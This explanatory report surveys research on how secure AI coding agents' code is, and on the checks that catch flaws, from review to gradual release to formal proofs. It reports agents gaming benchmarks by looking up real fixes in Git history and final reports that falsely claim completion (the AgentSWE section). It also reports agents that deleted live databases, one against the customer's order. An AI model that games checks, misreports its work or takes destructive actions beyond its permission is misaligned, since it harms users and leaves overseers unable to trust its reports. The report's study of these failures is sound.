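*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often agents write such code. (Vibe coding means describing a program to a model and accepting the code with little review.) The benchmark contains 186 features from real Python projects, each of which a developer had once written with a security flaw that the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Functional tests then checked whether the feature worked, and security tests checked for the old flaw.

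SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working features on 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate among the paper's 12 combinations of harness and model. But its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests.

One task was to write Django's `verify_password()` function. The project's secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version gave the correct answer in that case but returned it immediately, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

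The benchmark contains only features that a human developer got wrong, so the 79.3% doesn't apply to ordinary code. The result shows that agents repeat many of the same mistakes, but not that they are worse than people, because the original human versions all fail the security tests.

Endor Labs, a software-security company, keeps a public leaderboard of newer agents on SusVibes and adds a check for cheating, as its *Is AI Coding Safe?* describes. The leaderboard began with an earlier set of 200 tasks, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with those above. The table shows the paper's result alongside figures from Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, Haynes's *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records in the Agent Security League* (2026), and Hyrax (2026), a second-hand summary of the June results. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

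| Harness and model | Results from | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Working solutions that are vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | SusVibes paper (2026) | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79 |
| The same, run by Endor Labs | February 2026 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 86 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 72 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 91.1 | 22.9 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 59.8 | 19.0 | 68 |
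| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 72 |

Newer agents are much better at making features work, and the best secure score has about doubled. But roughly seven in ten of their working solutions are still vulnerable. According to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*, Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken the lead on both measures.

These scores are approximate. Some agents looked up the real fix in the project's Git history, and others seemed to remember it from training, so Endor Labs now excludes some tasks. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* also describes scoring errors. The secure score for Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 7.8% to 11.2% in a later version of the leaderboard. The gap between working and secure code is far larger than that change.

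### What planning and testing for security changed

Telling an agent which flaw to avoid helped only a little. In Zhao and colleagues' main runs, which included a general reminder about security, Claude Sonnet 4 had a secure score of 11.8%, and 57.0% of its solutions worked. When they also named the exact type of flaw, the secure score rose to 15.1%, while the share of working solutions fell to 55.4%. Asking the agent to choose the likely flaws itself raised the secure score to 14.5%, but only 50.0% of its solutions worked. It chose about seven types of flaw per task, although on average only one applied, and it often missed the right one.

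*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do differently when they write secure code. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model whose code was less secure, on SusVibes features that both had got working. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the unstated security requirement, or to test for it, in a way that addressed the real flaw. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, such planning and testing were both more common in the secure ones, though the correlations were modest (0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing).

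Easy tasks might encourage both planning and safer code, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that planning makes code safer. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen on about 1,650 examples. Most were coding sessions, but in 205 exercises the model had to either work out a feature's security requirements before coding or write tests that could distinguish a vulnerable version from a secure one. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of coding sessions without these exercises.

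The exercises clearly helped on AutoBaxBench, where agents write web back ends (the part of a website that runs on the server) from scratch. The untrained model wrote secure, working programs for 18.5% of the tasks, compared with 24.1% after the coding sessions alone and 32.2% after both the sessions and the exercises. When the task was to add features to existing repositories, the coding sessions alone lowered the rate from 13.3% to 10.0%, and including the exercises raised it only to 12.7%.

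Further training helped in both settings. One method rewarded the model for passing functional and security tests, with the full reward only for passing both. This worked well for back ends, where about 30% of practice attempts earned the full reward, but less well in existing repositories, where about 15% did. A second method worked better in repositories. It gave one copy of the model a hint about the flaw and trained another copy, which didn't see the hint, to imitate the first. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw that weren't in the training data, the second method raised the secure score from 7.7% to 19.2%.

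On BaxBench, a separate set of back-end tasks, the secure score rose by at most 6.9 points. The training also improved Qwen's results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 4.1 points, so it didn't make the model worse at ordinary coding. But Qwen started from a low base, and the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would help a frontier model.

### Copying flaws from nearby code

Agents read a lot of existing code before they write their own, and maintainers usually want them to follow its conventions. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents also copy its security flaws. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the surrounding code.

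In the first experiment, three agents each wrote 96 back ends. The folder for each new program held either just the task description or also up to five finished applications that the new program didn't need. The researchers had made a secure and an insecure version of each of these applications. Compared with having no applications in the folder, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores with secure and insecure applications differed by 12.5 points.

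Insecure neighbouring code had little consistent effect when its type of flaw couldn't occur in the new program. Agents therefore seem to copy particular insecure patterns rather than write less secure code in general.

The second experiment used five real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a program can read or write past the end of the memory set aside for its data unless the programmer checks the limits. The researchers removed code at 20 places that had once contained a memory fault and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it.

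Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and the smallest drop was 25 points.

The 35.4 points should be compared with the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours in the first experiment, because the C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code. The effect was probably larger in the C and C++ tasks because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do them. The researchers also picked places with a close match elsewhere in the project, so the average effect for all coding tasks is likely to be smaller. Such matches aren't rare, though, as an automatic search found a possible one for 253 of the 804 faults they considered.

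Sun and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompt. Asking agents to follow the project's structure and style, as many developers routinely do, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

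In the back-end experiment, the warning reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, but it also reduced the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure. A reminder takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but fixing the old flaw removes the bad example for every later task.

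### Asking the agent to review its code

Agents could often find these flaws when asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code written by three of the models and asked each agent whether its own code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases.

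The models rarely mentioned the problem unless asked directly. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. A loop that relies on the agent to volunteer a warning will miss nearly all of these flaws, so the review has to be a separate step.

Such a step could remove many flaws, but the 69.9% doesn't show how many. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions are vulnerable. If a review catches 70% of them and the agent repairs every one it catches, 15 vulnerable solutions remain. A second review by the same model may catch less than 70% of those, because it has already missed them once. The review may also raise false alarms about the 50 sound solutions, and each needless edit could break something. Sun and colleagues asked only about vulnerable code, so their experiment doesn't measure the rate of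 false alarms, and they didn't ask the agents to repair the flaws they found.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested a round of review and repair on 26 short Python tasks with four Claude models. A reviewing model listed the weaknesses in each program, and the model that had written it then revised it. Two scanners, which search code for known risky patterns, checked each program before and after the revision. The average number of warnings fell by 42%, from 1.34 per program to 0.78.

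When the writing model also received the scanners' own warnings, the drop was 57%. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the same scanners supplied the warnings and measured the result, much as when an agent can see the tests used to grade its code. Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of the revisions also introduced a new kind of warning. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, gained only 9% from the review alone. Surikov counted only warnings, so a revision could improve its score by dropping a feature.

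### Whether more rounds help or harm

The extra round in Surikov's experiment was meant to improve security, but most rounds in everyday work have another purpose, such as adding a feature or making the program faster. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested how requests like these affect secure code. The researchers had GPT-4o revise ten short C and Java programs, each ten times in a row, after scanners and expert reviewers had found the originals free of flaws. The model received no test results or scanner warnings, and nobody corrected its work between rounds.

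The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to the most flaws (158), followed by requests for speed (124), general requests to improve the code (67) and requests for better security (38). In the first round of one series, the model responded to a request for speed by removing a check on memory limits.

The best-known figure from this experiment is a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds. The paper doesn't give the starting point for that percentage, and the original programs had no known flaws, so it is unclear what the rise is measured against. The trend across rounds is clearer evidence, though it comes from only ten programs and one model that is now old.

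*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 short programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds, 43.7% of GPT-4o's series had more scanner warnings than they started with. The rates for GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were between 4.2% and 10.5%, but those figures include only the most serious warnings, so they don't show that these models did better than GPT-4o.

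Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any revision that added a scanner warning. This kept the scanner's count from rising, but another model that read the finished code found hidden damage in 20.8% of the series, compared with 12.5% without the rule. If each method had 96 series, as in the main experiment, those percentages correspond to 20 cases and 12, a difference that could be due to chance. But one case shows how a scanner can miss a loss of protection. When asked to simplify the code, the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner looks for risky code, and the deletion left nothing for it to match.

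Rounds that focus on security have had better results. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), up to three rounds of self-criticism improved the security of code from all five models tested. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed nearly 6,000 attempts to write configuration files for cloud services, in which the model received a scanner's findings after each round. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three repair rounds, then slipped to 82.6% by the fifth. Attempts ended once they passed everything, so the later averages cover the harder cases.

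Agyekum and Santos found that 13.8% of repair attempts made a previously passing check fail by a broad count, and 3.3% by a strict one. One check can apply to several parts of a configuration. The broad count can include checks that were already failing for one part, while the strict count leaves out real damage to a single part, so the true rate is probably in between. The model later repaired over a third of these failures. They were more common after large rewrites, with an average of 140 changed lines compared with 54 in other rounds. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are now old.

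Security tends to get worse when the model changes code for another reason and nothing checks what it removed. More rounds of revision aren't harmful in themselves. In a loop that adds features, the security tests therefore need to run after every change, even those that seem unrelated to security.

### Security in agents' pull requests

Flaws also turn up in the code that agents submit to real projects. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found 675 pull requests that concerned security among the 33,596 from GitHub behind the merge rates given earlier. They scanned each project's code before and after the change and found that 104 (15.4%) of the 675 introduced at least one new warning.

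More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient regular expressions, which an attacker can sometimes use to keep a server busy for a long time. Another 13% were for command injection, where a user's input can become part of a command the server runs, and 10% were for path traversal, as in the download function. Projects merged 52.4% of the 675 pull requests, including many of the flawed ones, according to Rabbi and colleagues.

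A scanner warning doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable, and the study has no human pull requests for comparison. The 15.4% could also be too low, since scanners tend to miss the removal of existing protections.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, using different search terms and checking the results by hand. The agents were most often doing supporting work, such as adding tests, documentation or better error handling, rather than fixing a known flaw. Projects merged these pull requests less often than others and took longer to review them, which suggests that reviewers were more careful.

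That extra care may depend on knowing that security is at stake. Both studies found their pull requests by searching for security terms, so they would probably miss one that only added a download page. SusVibes suggests that agents overlook security in such ordinary features, and a busy reviewer has less reason to look for a problem there.

### Packages that don't exist

A flaw can also come from code the agent didn't write. Most programs use packages, software that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python. A model's code may require a package that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. With one-shot generation, the invented name stays in the answer until somebody tries to install the package. A coding agent usually detects the error at once, because the installation fails.

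But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker has published harmful code under the name a model invents, the installation succeeds, and the tests may pass too if the package does roughly what the name suggests. The loop adds to the danger, because installing the package or running the tests can execute the attacker's code on the agent's machine. The benchmarks above don't show how often this happens, because they test the code an agent writes and not the packages it chooses. A successful installation shows only that somebody registered the name, so a new package needs a separate check before the agent installs it.

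## Shipping code that nobody has read, and the checks that can help

Someone who reads the diff carefully could notice many of the faults described so far, such as a missing path check or an unfamiliar package. But agents can now write changes faster than a team can review them.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team spends ten hours a day on review, at half an hour per change, so it can review 20 changes a day. If agents raise the number of changes from 16 a day to 40, the team can let 20 unread changes pile up every day, cut each review to 15 minutes, or merge half the changes unread. Otherwise it has to find more reviewers or have the agents make fewer changes.

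Waiting times rise well before the team reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from submission to finished review is

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the team can review in a day and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 20, the average is a quarter of a working day when 16 changes arrive and a full day when 19 do. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. A modest rise in output can therefore cause a long delay.

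Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer at companies that adopted agents. The survey reported in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) also found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells software for finding the causes of bugs.

### How often agents' changes merge without review

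Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received work from both people and agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the figure of about 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's rose from five hours to eight.

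Those shares count every pull request equally, so the busiest projects dominate them. The next table instead weights each project equally. It shows who took part in reviewing the average project's merged pull requests over the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes went unreviewed.

| Human reviewers | Agents' pull requests (%) | People's pull requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
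| Nobody | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Only the person who submitted the change or started the agent | 40.1 | 21.5 |
| One other person | 4.6 | 18.7 |
| Several people | 20.8 | 29.3 |

Whether these figures show more or less independent review of agents' changes than of people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is an independent reader, and 65.5% of agents' changes had one, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and 25.4% of agents' changes had an independent reader. The person is probably partly independent, because someone who wrote the request but not the code can spot a coding mistake fairly easily but may not notice that the request was unclear.

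GitHub's records also leave out any reading that happens elsewhere. A developer may study an agent's changes in an editor before opening the pull request, and the project will still appear to have merged them without review.

### Whether reviews are getting shallower

A review can consist of one click, so the number of reviews shows little about how thorough they were. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

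Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller, either.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also approve more and comment less, and developers were improving the agents throughout the period. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't separate complacency from justified trust. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that could reflect a longer queue rather than more time spent reading.

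Agarwal and colleagues found that oversight had increased, which they describe as the opposite of this finding. Both could be right, because a project can start reviewing nearly all its agents' changes while each review becomes more superficial. The studies also cover different periods, and most of the drop in unreviewed merges came after the data on the 400 reviewers ended.

### What reviewers catch

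For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers looked for visible effects of review in 11,048 closed pull requests and inspected 717 by hand. In 15.4% of the merged ones, a reviewer gave feedback that led to changes or added commits directly. Clear failures by the agent accounted for only 35.7% of the rejections, and another 33.1% had no visible reason, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how many faults reviewers caught.

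METR's blind review is better evidence of what careful readers can do, because the maintainers who took part found real bugs in patches that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes, so human review has something like a false-alarm rate too.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied why review might be changing. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label passages in a random sample of 3,100, and built a diagram of the causes that practitioners proposed. The most common starting point in the diagram is the volume of code to review, which leads people to skim and wears them out. Polished code may make the problem worse, because reviewers relax when a change looks professional. An agent's code also often arrives without a clear reason for its design, so reviewers have to work out what it is for before judging whether it is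 right.

Some of these causes could reinforce themselves. A reviewer who skims today's change learns less about the program, and so is less able to review next month's. The diagram shows hypotheses, not how strong the effects are. Its sources are people who chose to write about code review, some of whom sell review tools, and an AI may have written part of the text.

### When the agent's summary is wrong

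A reviewer with little time will probably start with the agent's summary and may read nothing else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared such summaries with what had happened. It gave coding agents 25 large jobs that involved building or changing other AI agents. Ten jobs started from nothing, ten added features to existing products, and five involved raising a benchmark score. The coding agent saw a written requirement and a few example cases, and the finished product was then tested on hidden cases.

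In the main experiment, which ran five models in the Codex harness, the researchers could check 42 final reports on new products and 19 on benchmark scores. Nine of these 61 reports (about 15%), six on new products and three on benchmark scores, claimed that something was complete when the run's own logs, files or test feedback showed otherwise. The researchers found no such contradiction in any report that admitted partial failure. Claims of success therefore need checking, even though admissions of failure look fairly trustworthy.

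Fifteen percent is also too low an estimate of how often a summary would mislead a customer. Of the 50 new products, 20 scored zero on the hidden cases. In 11 runs, the last score on the example cases was at least 90 out of 100, but those products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A coding agent could accurately report that its examples had passed and still deliver a product that barely worked. These were very hard jobs, though, and the rates for a one-line bug fix are probably much lower.

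The finished products misreported their work too. In 13 of the 33 cases where a coding agent delivered a changed product, the product reported results that its own logs or saved data contradicted. One product, meant to document changes to a project, left four of its five required sections empty on every hidden case and still reported the job as complete.

In eight of the ten product-editing jobs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted, the raw test feedback identified a requirement that the final version still broke, so a reviewer could have learned of the failure from that feedback. A harness can attach the original test output to a pull request automatically, which is safer than relying on the model's account of it.

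### Faulty code and harmful commands

In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. The security company Wiz browsed the site as an ordinary visitor would. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, it found a database key within minutes in the JavaScript sent to every visitor's browser. With the key, anyone could read and change the whole database without logging in.

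Fortune (2026) reports that the key gave access to private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses and the credentials of about 1.5 million agents. An attacker could have impersonated popular agents or rewritten their posts. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Moltbook fixed the problem after Wiz contacted it. Like the path traversal flaw, the problem didn't affect normal use, so ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

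An agent can also do damage without writing any faulty code. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a similar case from April 2026, in which the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

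Code review can't prevent this second kind of failure, because the harm happens while the agent is working, before there is a diff to read. Nine seconds is also too short for a person to notice and step in. The useful protections are limits on what the agent can do, such as withholding the live system's passwords, requiring a person's approval for destructive commands and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them.

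Neither kind of incident shows how common such failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages because of AI code. A company that releases enough software will eventually have an outage, whoever writes the code. A fair comparison would need the number of outages per change for both agents and people.

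### What each check can find

Teams have several other ways to catch faults. The table compares them with human review.

| Check | Best at finding | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Misread requests, awkward design, missing safeguards | Subtle faults in long or polished changes | Skilled people's time |
| Review by another model | Familiar kinds of bug, conflicts between files | Mistakes that both models make, faults that appear only when the code runs | Computing and sorting out false alarms |
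| Static analysis | Known risky patterns | Wrong behaviour, deleted safeguards | Sorting through warnings |
| Held-out tests | Wrong behaviour in the cases they cover | Cases nobody thought of | Writing the tests and keeping them hidden |
| Gradual release | Crashes and slowdowns in real use | Silent leaks, faults that need unusual conditions | Monitoring, slower releases and harm to the first users |
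| Machine-checked proof | Any violation of the stated property | Anything outside that property or its assumptions | Stating the property and building the proof |

Review by another model is the easiest of these checks to add, but detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. A practitioner whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected claims that CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false-positive rate, but it is unclear what the 15% measures. Suppose ten of 100 changes contain a bug and the tool finds about eight of them. If it also flags 15% of the 90 sound changes, it raises 13 or 14 false alarms, and most of its warnings are wrong. If the 15% is instead the share of its warnings that are wrong, it raises only one or two false alarms. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than natural ones.

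Research results are less favorable. In the experiments described earlier, agents found the specific flaw in about 70% of their own vulnerable C and C++ solutions, and Claude models caught 42% to 65% of cheating on repository tasks. In Iyengar's results, the model that screened patches also raised false alarms, discarding about 23% of the correct ones.

A reviewing model that only reads code may also be unable to tell whether the code works. Wang and colleagues had a model score the source code of the new products on eight aspects of quality. When the weakest coding model was excluded, products that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for code quality, while the others averaged 45.8. Running the products was far more informative. In 157 of 270 runs on hidden cases, the product failed a basic requirement, usually because it stopped with an error or ran out of time.

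Static analysis is practical to run on every change, but its detection rate is hard to establish. Studies of AI-written code often measure security by scanner warnings, so they can't show how many flaws the scanners miss. Scanners are known to miss deleted safeguards, such as the input check in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Held-out tests are better at finding false passes, as the gap between visible and hidden results in SpecBench shows. Wang and colleagues found a gap even when the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. When coding agents tried to improve a benchmark score, the version they selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the held-out ones.

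A developer can easily paste a held-out test's failure into the agent's next prompt, and the test is then no longer held out. Held-out tests can also fail correct code, as OpenAI's audits of benchmark tests showed.

### Releasing a change gradually

A company can also look for faults in real use by first releasing the new version to perhaps 1% of users and watching for crashes, errors and delays. If it finds no problems, it releases the version to more users in steps. Otherwise, it rolls back, switching those users to the previous version.

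The first stage of a gradual release has to handle enough requests to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault breaks one request in 10,000. If the new version handles 1,000 requests before the company widens the release, the chance that at least one fails is only about 10%. With 50,000 requests, the chance is above 99%. This calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely in every request, which isn't true of many faults.

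*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers that handle traffic to its Microsoft 365 products. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before causing an outage in November. A short trial on a small share of users would probably not have revealed the bug. Microsoft said AI agents had played no part in the outage.

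Some damage also produces no error. A gradual release wouldn't have caught Moltbook's open database unless somebody was watching for suspicious access. And switching back to the old code doesn't recover stolen data or restore deleted records.

Urgent security fixes make gradual release harder. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that technology teams are rushing to repair flaws that AI has found, and that some of the patches have caused system failures. A gradual release limits the damage from a faulty patch, but leaves users who do not yet have the patch exposed to the original flaw for longer. Published figures on how often gradual release catches faults would help companies weigh those risks, but such figures are hard to find.

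### What a machine-checked proof covers

All these checks sample a program's behaviour or look for signs of trouble. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Proof differs most from testing when there are many possible inputs. An eight-byte input has 2^64 possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. A proof can cover them all together by showing, for example, that the program checks the input's length before reading it, whatever the input contains.

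Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is small and has itself been verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past it. An edit loop that uses this kind of checker therefore avoids the build-up of false passes that affects loops based on tests. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

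Until recently, proofs took experts so long that they were impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to crash it. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

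EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proof that, from 239 points where fuzz tests enter the libraries, the program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any permitted input smaller than 64 megabytes. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and RISC-V, a type of processor. It doesn't automatically extend to other ways of calling the libraries.

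The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. The checker verifies the proofs, so people only have to read the property being proved and the assumptions, and decide whether both are right.

For example, a proof that the download function never misuses memory would be valid even for the version with the path traversal flaw, which can return the site's settings file without any memory error. To rule out the attack, a proof must show that the function returns a file only if it is inside the reports folder, whatever name a visitor sends.

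Even a proof of that property would rest on assumptions. The corrected function works out where the path leads and then opens the file. If an attacker replaces the file between those two steps with a link to the settings, the function returns the settings. A proof that assumes files don't change between the steps wouldn't cover this attack.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the hard part of verification has moved from building proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a verification company, so they benefit if deciding what to prove still needs experts. Their main example, however, is a successful use of AI by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 describe part of Anthropic's own software in formal languages, which led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the method is very good at finding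 bugs, but they do not accept that it shows the rest of the code is correct.

TLA+, one of the languages Cherny used, describes a system's design, not its finished code. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a correct design can still lead to incorrect code, and that some properties people care about can't be written in TLA+ at all. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the gap between design and code by proving properties of the compiled program, the version the processor runs.

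Proof can also find bugs that model review misses. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. This is the company's own account, and it gives no detection rate to compare with other checks.

For now, proofs are most practical when the property to be proved is short to state and applies to many programs, such as "never crashes". A property such as "maintainers will find this easy to change" can't be proved because it has no precise definition. For a new business application, a full description of the correct behaviour might be nearly as long as the program, and somebody would have to review that description instead of the code.

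### When nobody needs to read the code

Some code isn't worth reading. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d the chance that a review would catch it, L the loss the fault would cause, and c the cost of the review. Reading the code pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent writes a script to sort copies of some holiday photos. Even if p is 20%, d is 50% and a failure would waste $20 worth of time, a review saves only $2 on average, much less than the cost of half an hour of a programmer's time. For a change to a payment system, p might be only 2%, but if a fault would cost $100,000, a review with the same d saves $1,000 on average.

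This is the best argument for accepting unread code in disposable software. A prototype may last one afternoon, and somebody can check a chart by comparing a few of its values with the original data. The argument also applies to riskier code if isolation reduces L. When a program runs on a copy of the data, without internet access or passwords, many of its mistakes can do little harm.

Projects seem to review some kinds of agent-written change less than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged at least some work without review, 69% of agents' merged changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of work. The researchers think projects choose what to review according to risk.

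Reviewing tests less carefully than other code may be a mistake, though. A weak test can't crash the live program, but it can let faulty changes through for years, especially if the same agent wrote both the test and the code. A team short of reviewers might do better to read the tests closely and skim the code they cover.

The other difficulty is that L can change after a team decides not to read the code. A prototype may gain real users, or somebody may connect an isolated tool to a company database. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Carrier Management, said Moltbook's popularity "exploded before anyone thought to check whether the database was properly secured." A team that accepts unread code therefore needs to decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as the first outside user, the first stored password or the first connection to live data.
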